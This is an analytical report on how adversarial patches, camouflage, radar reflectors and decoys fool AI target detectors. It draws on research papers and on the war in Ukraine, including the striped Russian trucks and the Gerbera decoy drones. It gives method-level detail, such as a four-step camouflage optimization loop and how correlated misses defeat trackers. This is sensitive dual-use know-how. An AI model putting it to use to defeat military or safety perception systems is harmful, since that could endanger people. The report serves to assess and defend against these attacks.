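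### Why the two tests disagree

Sixty meters is nearly 200 feet, about twice the height at which RAND's patches gave out. Part of the explanation may be the lens. The number of pixels a patch gets is:

pixels across the patch = patch width × picture width in pixels / width of ground in view

The drone in the car park had a 24 mm lens and a sensor about 23.5 mm wide, so from 60 meters its images covered a strip of ground about 59 meters wide. If the images were 1,920 pixels wide, the 1.19-meter patch spanned 1.19 × 1,920 / 59, or about 39 pixels.

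A common wide-angle lens captures a strip of ground 1.5 times as wide as the drone's altitude. If RAND's drone had such a lens and filmed the same patch, the patch would cover 50 pixels at 100 feet, 39 at about 130 feet and 12 at 400 feet. On these assumptions, the lens alone would explain most of the difference in altitude, and a larger patch or sharper video could explain the rest.

Detectors often shrink images before processing them, so the detail they receive depends on more than the camera's pixel count. Woo and Lee shrank their images to 256 pixels on a side. At that size, the patch in the car park would be about five pixels wide and the car about 20 pixels long. The patch would be reduced to a few colored blotches, which may be why random patterns harmed detection so much in the digital tests.

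Du and colleagues also optimized their patches on 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park where they tested them, whereas RAND's patches had to work in a landscape they had not been optimized on. I suspect this difference mattered at least as much as the pixels. An army hiding a fixed site could photograph it from the air beforehand, but a moving vehicle passes through many backgrounds.

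Finally, the two studies measured success differently. One used the drop in the detector's objectness score, which counts in the attacker's favor even in frames where the detector still finds the car. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model drew a correct box around the Jeep.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. They did not test this, and the required size depends heavily on the camera. A roof patch a quarter as long as the car spans a quarter as many pixels from any height. If an aircraft zooms in until a truck is clearly recognizable, the patch on it also becomes clearer.

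The football-field estimate makes more sense if the searcher can recognize vehicles from very few pixels. Zhang and colleagues recommend building a model that can do this, or running several models on differently sized versions of each picture, since a patch is unlikely to fool them all. Both ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

### One patch from many angles

A patch stays the same once attached, while the camera keeps moving. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters. They printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 300 photographs per object. The table shows how often a classifier that the attacker had full knowledge of gave the specific wrong label the patch was designed to produce.

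| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

Success fell sharply beyond 3 meters, and at close range it dropped almost to zero at steep angles. The 66.9% in the middle row is an exception, so success evidently doesn't decline steadily as the angle steepens. The test used only seven objects, though, so a few unusual scenes could have produced that figure.

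Researchers often skip such photography and paste a tilted copy of the patch into a picture instead. For close, steep views, this shortcut predicted a 60% success rate, but the physical rate was 0.2%. Yuan and Zhang built 3D models of the scenes, attached the patch to the object's surface and rendered new views. Their method predicted 0% for the same close, steep views, and its overall prediction was within a percentage point of the physical rate of 45.3%. It was less reliable at longer distances, predicting 42% for head-on views beyond 3 meters, where the physical rate was 25%. Anyone using it for aerial pictures would need to check it against real flights first.

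In the rendered scenes, patches optimized for a single view almost never worked from other views. Expectation over transformation, which optimizes a patch over many views, considerably widened the range of views from which it worked, provided that the views used in optimization differed in angle, scale and position. Optimizing only over blurred or noisy images had almost no effect. Larger patches worked better, but they still failed when seen at too oblique an angle or from too far away.

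For a vehicle with a patch on its roof, the viewing angle could matter more than the distance. In RAND's example of a realistic mission, an aircraft at 25,000 feet looks at a target 250 kilometers away. From the target, the aircraft is less than two degrees above the horizon, so the camera sees the roof almost edge-on. A flat patch there shrinks to about 3% of its full apparent area, so the pattern would have to be on the vehicle's sides.

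Distance also blurs a patch, because neighboring colors merge when fewer pixels cover them. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to prevent this by building patches from larger single-color blocks. The US Air Force's research office funded the work. In digital tests on a known person detector, the best block patch cut average precision from 100% to 16%, while an earlier design cut it to 25%.

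The physical tests used patches displayed on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, with the camera moved from 2 to 9 meters away. The block patches usually outperformed the older patch. All the optimized patches tended to become less effective with distance, though the results varied considerably. Attackers can therefore reduce the blurring problem, but a result at 9 meters may not hold at 900.

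### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

Covering a vehicle completely gives the camera some of the pattern from every side. The most convincing recent test is by Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, who covered a full-size Audi in printed camouflage. Their targets were self-driving systems that merge the views from six cameras into an internal map of the surroundings, seen from above. The attack tries to make the map look as though the car were absent:

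1. Draw the car with a trial pattern in a driving simulator and compute the system's map.
2. Compute the map for the same scene without the car.
3. Measure the average difference between the two maps near the car's position.
4. Adjust the pattern to shrink that difference, and repeat over many scenes.

The attack had to compare only the part of the map near the car to work well. The car takes up about 3% of the map, so when the attack compared the whole map, the other 97% drowned out the useful signal and the camouflage had almost no effect. Attacking the detector's confidence score directly, as most earlier methods did, was also much less effective.

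On the real car, the camouflage removed 50% of the detections by the system used to design it, and 47%, 64% and 42% of those by three other systems. An earlier camouflage, designed for ordinary single-camera detectors, removed between 29% and 43%. Lyu and colleagues didn't photograph the car in a random pattern, so some of these losses may have occurred only because the car looked strange.

In simulation, the defender could recover much of the loss by retraining. The main system's average precision was 0.618 for a normally painted car and 0.191 for the camouflaged one. Training on 500 pictures of the camouflage raised the second figure to 0.615. A smaller system recovered less. Its average precision was 0.721 for normal paint and 0.285 for camouflage, which rose to 0.479 after retraining.

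However, the retrained systems were tested against the same camouflage. Designing a pattern took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor, so an attacker could make a new one, but would then have to print it and cover the vehicle again. Each type of vehicle also needs its own design. A defender who captures good pictures of the camouflage could probably retrain faster than an army could replace the camouflage on its vehicles.

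The Audi test is only indirect evidence about drones because all its cameras were at ground level. Other camouflage research is less applicable to the battlefield than its titles suggest. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. From one meter, such a model looks as large as a real car does from 24 meters, but air, haze and camera shake affect the image far less. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports success against unseen detectors and in the physical world, but its method edits single pictures and doesn't model a vehicle's shape or changes of viewpoint. *VFACamou* (2026) addresses views from drones, but it uses patterned clothing to hide people rather than vehicles.

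### Drones on the market

Most of these experiments used research models, which may lack protections found in finished products. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked three consumer drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without access to their software. These drones can follow a person automatically, and they maintain their distance by keeping the tracking box around the person the same size in the image.

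A person being followed by a drone opens an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The pattern makes the drone's tracker draw a smaller box, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies closer. The tracker then shrinks the box again, and the drone keeps approaching. Xie and colleagues drew commercial drones close enough to be caught in a net or made to crash. The attack always worked on a drone they built themselves and fully understood.

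This shows that a printed pattern can control a complete system in flight, including its steering. However, the drones were within about 20 meters, where an umbrella fills much more of the picture than it would from a reconnaissance aircraft. Drawing a drone closer would also be a poor defense if it carried explosives.

### Radar

Paint and ink have little effect on radar. To change a radar image, an attacker has to alter the energy that returns to the receiver. One way is to use a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar pulses straight back and appears as a bright spot. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can look as large to a radar as a target of 500 square meters, enough to obscure nearby objects.

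One study tested radar reflectors only in simulation. The researchers pasted radar images of ten types of military vehicle into larger radar scenes and trained a detector to find each vehicle and name its type, which it did with an average precision of 57%. Adding the computed reflection of a one-foot reflector at the center of each vehicle cut this to 32%, while reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors raised its average precision to 56%.

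Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide. They cite the retraining result and also argue that bright spots attract attention and might prompt the searcher to send a camera. Both points seem reasonable for small reflectors, but the retrained detector was tested only with a reflector in the position it had trained on. An adaptive attacker would move the reflectors, add more of them or use larger ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, but they expect that large enough ones could hide a whole scene.

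When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the successful academic attacks on this kind of radar recognition had all been digital. The simulation is therefore useful evidence that retraining can defeat one simple trick, but weak evidence about what a capable opponent could do to a real radar.

### Keeping the model secret

In RAND's digital experiment, described earlier, keeping the model secret gave little protection. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% against a fully informed attacker and to 18% against one who knew nothing about it. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20%.

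Not knowing which detector a patch will face can matter more outdoors, where printing and distance have already weakened the patch. Bagley and colleagues designed patches against one model that detects people, then tried them on others. In digital tests, the patches still cut the average precision of some of these other detectors to between 27% and 44%, although the largest detector kept about 78%. In physical tests against the other detectors, the results were "not good enough to be reported".

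In the camouflaged Audi test, by contrast, the unfamiliar systems lost 51% of their detections on average, slightly more than the familiar one. The attack targeted a kind of internal map that all of them use. Secrecy probably protects a system roughly to the extent that the system is unusual, so an army that adapts a public model with a little data of its own may get less protection from secrecy than it expects.

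Attackers can also get hold of a secret model. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy the same commercial drone and reverse-engineer its model. An enemy usually can't buy a military drone, but it can collect the wreckage of one.

One response is to keep spare models by splitting the training data into several parts, training a separate model on each and deploying one. If the enemy steals it, the defender switches to another. Zhang and colleagues tested three such models. Against an uninformed attacker, each was only 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. They consider spare models worthwhile only when theft is likely.

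They also tried scrambling each picture's pixels with a secret method before classifying it. This made attacks much less effective, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 20% because image networks rely on patterns among neighboring pixels. It would also stop working if the enemy learned the scrambling method. Both defenses have significant drawbacks, though limiting what the enemy knows still seems worthwhile when it requires little sacrifice.

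### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues list sensor fusion among their main findings as a way to reduce the risk from adversarial attacks, but they did not test it. They argue that a printed patch on a vehicle won't fool a radar or a receiver that intercepts radio signals, so an attacker must defeat several sensors at once.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose three sensors each miss a vehicle 30% of the time, independently of one another, and each falsely reports one 5% of the time.

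| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Missed normally | Missed if the camera is always fooled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 22% | 51% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor reports it | 3% | 9% | 14% |

Under a majority vote, fooling one sensor more than doubles the number of missed vehicles. If a report from one sensor is enough to count as a detection, hiding a vehicle becomes much harder, but false alarms are about 20 times as common and a decoy has to fool only one sensor. People would also have to spend more time reviewing the detections.

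The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show that sensors may not. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three systems failed to detect her correctly.

The software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep following an object across all its sensors even when the label changes. The crash supports that advice, but it involved no attacker, so it can't show how well sensor fusion resists one.

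Researchers have also fooled two sensors at once. In 2021, a team including Yulong Cao and Qi Alfred Chen designed 3D-printed objects that a self-driving system's camera and lidar both failed to detect. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues made a patch that fooled visible-light and infrared detectors together. Both attacks relied on shape, which affects more kinds of sensor than color does. Radar is one of them, so adding it would not necessarily stop such an attack.

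An attacker can use a different measure against each sensor. A crew could cover a vehicle in camouflage against cameras, place reflectors around it against radar and keep its radio off. Each measure burdens the crew and can give the vehicle away, as a cluster of bright radar spots might. Fusion therefore probably makes hiding harder, but how much harder depends on how well these measures work together. RAND's experiments tested them only one at a time.

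## Camouflage and decoys against AI in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that use AI to find or follow targets, and both try to deceive the other side's sensors. Russia has painted trucks in zebra stripes, laid tires on its bombers and mixed foam decoys in with its attack drones. These cases are good evidence of what an army thinks is worth trying in wartime, but much weaker evidence of how often the tricks fool an AI system, because public accounts rest mostly on photographs, interviews and statements from the two armies.

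### AI guidance in the Hornet campaign

The stripes appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against supply trucks far behind the front. One of its main weapons is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with a polystyrene body. RFE/RL gives its reported price as $6,000. For *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an officer of Ukraine's First Azov Corps, which developed the tactic. The basic Hornet has a range of 50 kilometers, and the corps's modified drones can reach 250. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, a Russian blogger described Hornets following the roads at a height of about 200 meters and attacking almost silently.

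AI can recognize types of target for these drones and steer them in the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance), which matters because jamming can cut the radio link just as the drone closes in. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defense ministry credits AI with letting such drones work under heavy jamming. Altman's officer gave jamming less weight, putting it at about 10% of all Russian efforts against drones, and said AI also helps with navigation and lets a crew launch several drones at once.

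RFE/RL describes the Hornet's attack as "choose-and-forget". An operator selects an object, possibly one the AI has flagged, and the drone flies into it. *Ukraine's Hornet Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* (Khomenko) describes footage from April 2026 in which a Hornet hit trucks, reportedly with no manual correction in the final phase. Russia has similar technology. Its ZALA Z-16E reconnaissance drone can automatically detect, identify and track targets for the Lancet attack drone, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), a US Army War College publication.

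It is harder to establish how often AI-guided drones hit their targets. The Azov officer gave no hit rate. In *Ukraine uses AI-guided drones to disrupt Russian supply lines*, Copeland and Brown reported for BBC Verify that the analyst Clément Molin had confirmed 150 destroyed vehicles more than 20 kilometers from the front, probably only part of the total. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of drones launched, and measuring the AI's contribution would require the hit rate of similar drones without it.

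### Why plain stripes can hide a truck

Pictures of the painted trucks began to circulate in late May 2026. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) described two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tires. The name "dazzle" comes from a British naval paint scheme of 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

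Unlike the patches in the field tests, the stripes don't have to be optimized against a known detector. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector learns from labeled pictures which colors, patterns and textures go with which label. If all the Russian trucks in those pictures are dark green, the detector learns to associate dark green with Russian trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the training pictures.

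A toy calculation shows how this can be enough. Suppose a detector adds up evidence for "military truck" as log-odds. It starts at −2, then adds 2 for the outline, 2 for the green paint and 1 for the wheels. A green truck scores 3, which is a confidence of 95%. Stripes that hide the color and the wheels leave only the outline, so the score falls to 0 and the confidence to 50%. A drone that reports only objects above 70% would not report the truck. Removing evidence is enough here, though an optimized pattern would also add evidence against "truck". Real networks don't add up features so neatly, but in Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on car roofs had much of the effect of an optimized one.

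A detector strict enough to avoid flagging civilian vehicles is easier to evade with paint. Training it to detect trucks of any color could make paint less effective, but it could also flag civilian trucks on the same roads. De Cubber pointed out that an army wouldn't want a detector for military buses to generalize to school buses. Lowering the detection threshold has the same drawback.

Paint also works only on sensors that respond to it. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that stripes do little to change a truck's heat signature. Modern Ghana republished the report as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Newdick agrees that infrared sensors may work despite the stripes, especially at longer wavelengths. The stripes' effect on a Hornet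 therefore depends on which camera its detector uses.

### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain its detector on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Russia would then change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Retraining may take fewer pictures than that. In the simulated tests of the camouflaged Audi, 500 were enough to restore the main system's performance almost completely, and Newdick notes that developers can also train on computer-generated scenes.

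Once the detector has learned the pattern, the paint could make a truck easier to detect. Nothing else on the road looks like a zebra-striped truck, so Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train its drones to look for the stripes and treat anything with them as hostile. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

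Russia might stay ahead by varying the paint from truck to truck, and Newdick is unsure how hard it would be to train AI against endless patterns. It is unclear whether this has begun. On June 4, RFE/RL suggested that a truck with black-and-white swirls might show the patterns were already evolving, but Newdick's June 1 report shows a swirling pattern alongside the stripes. The two designs may have appeared together, perhaps because different units had different ideas.

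Ukraine's advantage, if it has one, is probably speed. The Azov officer told Altman that equipment can become obsolete within three months, and that every unit needs its own laboratory for modifying drones. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics. Ukraine may therefore have retrained its models on the stripes, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't confirm it.

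### What the operators still do

A person can easily see that a striped truck is a truck, so the value of the paint depends on how much of the targeting people still do. The Brave1 spokesperson said that a human always authorizes a strike. The Azov officer said that the drone can find, identify and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps's policy is for the operator to decide, and that "usually" a person does. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) reports that every drone still needs at least one operator because drones use only elements of machine vision.

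Newdick infers that the paint is meant to work during the search, before an operator has chosen a target. Once the operator picks a truck, the drone only has to follow the same object from one video frame to the next and no longer has to recognize it as a truck. Bold stripes may make the truck easier to follow, since they stand out from the road.

During the search, an operator watching one video feed will probably notice a zebra-striped truck even if the AI doesn't flag it. But an operator supervising five feeds may look closely only at what the AI flags, and so miss any striped truck that the AI misses. The stripes would therefore become more useful as Ukraine gives each operator more drones, and letting one operator supervise more drones is one of the main reasons for putting AI on them.

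A black-and-white truck is far more conspicuous to people than a dark green one. Newdick argues that the paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera. If operators do watch every flight, Russia may have made its trucks easier to find.

### Whether the stripes saved any trucks

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, insisted that the paint would not hinder strikes: "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports his claim without any figures. The Azov officer likewise said in June that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, and mentioned nets and men with shotguns every 50 meters along critical roads. Ukrainian commanders have a strong reason to discourage the paint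 whether or not it works.

France 24 quoted a Russian military blogger who thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms but added that only combat would show whether it worked. These doubts deserve somewhat more weight because they are unfavorable to the blogger's own side, but they are still an opinion about software the blogger had probably never seen.

Later commentary hasn't settled whether the stripes work. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, from UT Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory in July 2026, explains why they might but gives no count of trucks hit or missed.

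Video also can't settle whether zebra stripes fool the detectors. Ukraine publishes footage of burning trucks, but when a detector fails to recognize a truck, the drone flies on and there is nothing to publish. The stripes could therefore work most of the time even if many videos showed striped trucks burning.

A useful test would compare striped trucks with plain ones. Suppose 10% of the trucks on a road have stripes. If 10% of the trucks destroyed there are striped, the paint has made no apparent difference. If only 5% are, a striped truck faces about half the risk of a plain one. This comparison requires knowing how many trucks of each kind used the road, but outsiders see only part of the losses and very little of the traffic. Even with those counts, the result could be misleading, because striped trucks might carry more valuable cargo, travel at different hours or have better protection.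 Russia could learn more by choosing at random which trucks to paint and recording which ones came back.

### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that recognizes trucks after losing its radio link has to carry its model on board. If Russia recovers one in good condition, it may be able to extract the weights, unless the manufacturer has encrypted them or the drone erases them. Russian engineers could then use a white-box attack to compute a pattern designed to fool the model. Even without the weights, they could point the drone's working camera at painted trucks and see which ones it recognizes.

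The Azov officer's secrecy shows how seriously the corps takes the capture of its equipment. The officer named the Hornet and another drone, the Darts, but refused to name other types because Russia had not yet captured any, and said the corps could discuss them publicly once it had. The officer kept some communications equipment secret for the same reason. By this logic, Russia has probably already captured Hornets, which the corps had been receiving for almost a year.

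None of this establishes that Russia has recovered a working model. The officer talked about drones and radios, not model weights. The stripes aren't evidence of it either, since anyone who knows roughly how detectors learn could have thought of them. A strange pattern that kept working on one type of drone and failed on others would be stronger evidence.

### Tires on bombers

Russia had tried something similar before the Hornet campaign. In 2023, satellite pictures showed tires on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tires later appeared on other aircraft. Some observers thought they were makeshift armor against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* (2023) suggested that the tires broke up the aircraft's infrared signature to confuse missiles that use image matching, though nobody knew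 whether this worked.

Image matching is older than the detectors on a Hornet. A missile that uses it carries stored reference pictures, compares them with its seeker's image, and steers toward the best match. Ukraine had Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles with infrared seekers, and had reportedly fitted an infrared seeker to its Neptune missile. Tires placed on an aircraft can change its outline and its pattern of warm and cool areas, so they may affect a thermal seeker in a way that stripes on a truck don't.

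Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the best-known explanation for the tires on Russian aircraft in September 2024. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above if someone puts tires on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of its theory that the tires are meant to confuse missile seekers. The quoted remarks fall short of confirmation because Moore gave a general example without naming Russia, didn't describe a missile that missed, and was talking about computer vision models, which may behave differently from a missile's image matching.

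Moore mainly argued that soldiers who notice that an enemy has changed its appearance should be able to label new pictures and have the model retrained. If that takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the army has gained very little for a lot of effort. The Azov corps's drone laboratories are closer to what Moore wanted, although the officer said they modify drones and didn't mention retraining models.

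Aircraft losses, like truck losses, are a poor guide to whether camouflage works. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack four air bases in June 2025, dealing a major blow to Russia's bomber fleet. To tell from that attack whether laying tires on aircraft helped protect them, one would need to know which aircraft had tires on top and whether a person or an image matcher steered each drone in its last seconds.

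Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. These would help by causing a false positive, so that a missile hits empty concrete.

### Decoy drones and radar

Russia's largest documented deception effort uses decoy drones, mainly to fool radar and its operators. Since 2024, Russia has launched cheap drones called Gerbera, made mostly of foam, and Parodiya, made mostly of wood, alongside its Shahed-type attack drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which Ukrainian News' *Russian Armed Forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense* describes as a sphere partly covered in foil. Like a corner reflector, the lens sends radar pulses straight back, so a small decoy returns as strong an echo as a much larger Shahed.

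Estimates of the share of decoys among long-range drones vary with the period and how the drones are counted. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, counted 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, of which about 63% were Shahed types and most of the rest decoys. For December 2025, it put decoys at 38% of 5,131 drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) uses the same total but counts 3,065 strike drones, which leaves 40% as decoys. An Associated Press investigation, which Ukrinform's *AP* summarizes, put the share at more than half.

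Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. Russia launched an average of 181 drones a night in February, of which perhaps 67 were decoys. At Gerbera prices, those decoys would have cost $134,000 to $201,000. A single Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes the draining of Ukraine's air defenses as the critical effect of Russia's new drone tactics. Ukraine has reduced the cost imbalance with its Sting interceptor drone, which Maurin prices at $2,500, about the same as a Gerbera.

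The success of these decoys is poor evidence about how AI would perform, because the Associated Press describes people making split-second decisions about echoes that look identical on radar. An AI classifier that received only those echoes would have the same problem. A system that also had a camera, or tracked each drone's behavior over time, might do better. In 2024, The War Zone reported that General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, expected advanced algorithms to dismiss a crude decoy such as an inflatable jet immediately. He was arguing for better decoys and cited no test.

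Maurin wants to aim deception directly at the algorithms. He fought at Pokrovsk and then founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating military signatures. In January 2025, he made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have taken. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed soldiers coming out to check. The call fooled people, but Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because he sells decoys and would benefit from claiming more.

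His hypothesis is that an unfamiliar fake signature may work at first, but that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will later recognize it. Humphreys predicted much the same life cycle for the stripes. Even a decoy that fails might use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention before the system rejects it. However, United24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (2026) reports that Russia has also used Gerberas to gather electronic intelligence, to attack, and to carry smaller attack drones. Even if a classifier correctly identified every Gerbera, Ukraine would still have to decide which ones to shoot down.

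## How much robustness a military mission needs

How much deception an army can tolerate depends mainly on the consequences of each error. A Hornet drone might still be worth buying even if Russia's striped trucks could fool it half the time, because a wasted drone costs little. A system that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones could be useless even if it errs far less often.

### A break-even test

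Let B be the value of a correct result, L the loss from a deceived one, and q the share of uses in which the enemy deceives the system. On average, a use is worth (1 − q) × B − q × L, which stays above zero as long as:

q < B / (B + L)

Suppose a decoy makes a cheap attack drone miss, and the lost drone is worth a twentieth of what a hit would have been worth. (At the Hornet's reported price of $6,000, a hit would be worth $120,000.) L is then 0.05B, and using the drone is worthwhile until the enemy deceives it about 95% of the time. Now suppose a deceived system directs a strike onto friendly forces, and commanders consider this 20 times as bad as a correct strike is good. L is then 20B, and using the system is worthwhile only until the enemy deceives it 4.8% of the time.

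Both cases are invented, but their limits are so far apart that rough guesses about B and L will often be enough to decide whether a model is acceptable. The best CIFAR-10 model described earlier fails on about 26% of pictures when a fully informed attacker makes small changes to them. That error rate would be fine for the cheap drone but far too high for the second case. The model also gets about 6% of unaltered pictures wrong, so if every error meant hitting friendly forces, it would exceed the second case's limit even without an attacker.

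The formula compares using the system with doing nothing, which is rarely the real alternative. If soldiers without AI would achieve value V per use, the limit becomes (B − V) / (B + L). If V is 0.6B, the drone's limit drops from 95% to 38%, and the limit for strikes that could hit friendly forces from 4.8% to 1.9%.

Human review, by contrast, raises the limit. If reviewers catch nine out of ten deceived results before any harm follows, the expected loss per deception falls from 20B to 2B, and the limit rises from 4.8% to 33%. This requires reviewers who have enough time and don't fall for the same trick.

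The hardest number to estimate is q, because the enemy partly chooses it. A trial that spreads attacks evenly over all kinds of targets will probably understate the risk, since a real opponent will concentrate on causing the most harmful errors. The same detector can also be acceptable for one kind of error and not for another, because missing a truck may do almost no harm while flagging a civilian bus could do a great deal.

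### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A camera usually gets more than one look at a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch that works in 99% of video frames would leave the AI with one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, one frame in a hundred comes to:

100 frames / 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds

They thought this would be enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately. A truck at 60 km/h covers about 56 meters between detections, so the algorithm would have to connect sightings that far apart. The chance of no detection in a given ten seconds is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). If the detector also reports a nonexistent vehicle in one frame out of a hundred, half of its reports are false, and the algorithm has to work out which ones lie along a plausible path.

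The calculation assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, as Zhang and colleagues state in a note. But successive frames are only a thirtieth of a second apart. In that time the truck moves about half a meter and the light and viewing angle barely change, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

In a simple model of this, frames succeed or fail together in blocks. The detector still finds the truck in 1% of frames, but the detections are clustered.

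| Frames that succeed or fail together | Average time between sightings | Distance covered at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 56 m |
| 10 | 33 seconds | 560 m |
| 30 (one second) | 100 seconds | 1.7 km |
| 300 (ten seconds) | 17 minutes | 17 km |

With one-second blocks, the algorithm would have to recognize the same truck after 1.7 kilometers of road, which is hopeless if other trucks are nearby.

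There is good evidence that misses do come in runs. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, optimized it to cause long runs of misses, and tested it on four tracking programs.

| Tracker | Longest gap without the pattern | Longest gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8 frames | 47 frames |
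| QDTrack | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 frames | 8 frames |

The attack's overall success rate against DeepSORT was 57%. If each frame had failed independently at that rate, the chance of 74 failures in a row starting at any given frame would be less than one in 10¹⁸. Even without the pattern, DeepSORT lost the pedestrian for up to 10 frames in a row.

DeepSORT and ByteTrack build their tracks from a detector's output, so they lose the person when the detector does. SiamRPN++ works without a detector, by looking for the patch of image that best matches its target, which is probably why the pattern barely affected it. But someone has to show it the target first, so it can help follow a truck only after the truck has been found.

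Giving a tracker a memory has mixed effects. *See No Evil* (2025) attacked a tracker with an eight-frame memory. The tracker performed fairly well with one or two corrupted frames, but five in a row cut its tracking score from 89 to 35 out of 100. A longer memory helped against short attacks. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) planted false tracks in the memory or corrupted stored features, so that an error in one frame carried over into later ones. Those attacks altered the video digitally or simulated interference with the sensor, but *PapMOT* (2025) used printed patches to stop trackers from linking the same object across frames. Detections every few seconds are of little use if the tracker can't link them.

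The 3.3 seconds is therefore close to a best case for the searcher if the patch works 99% of the time. But that assumption favors the attacker, since RAND's own patches stopped working above about 100 feet. The searcher can also break up a run of misses by circling, zooming or sending a second drone, and ten views from different directions may help more than a thousand frames from one.

### The cheapest trick

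An opponent can defeat a perception system without adversarial machine learning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with a stop sign in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Many papers had justified their defenses by the danger that someone might subtly alter a sign to make self-driving cars crash. That takes expertise and may not work on the real system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which works in any light, from any angle and at any distance. Signs also fall over without an attacker, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

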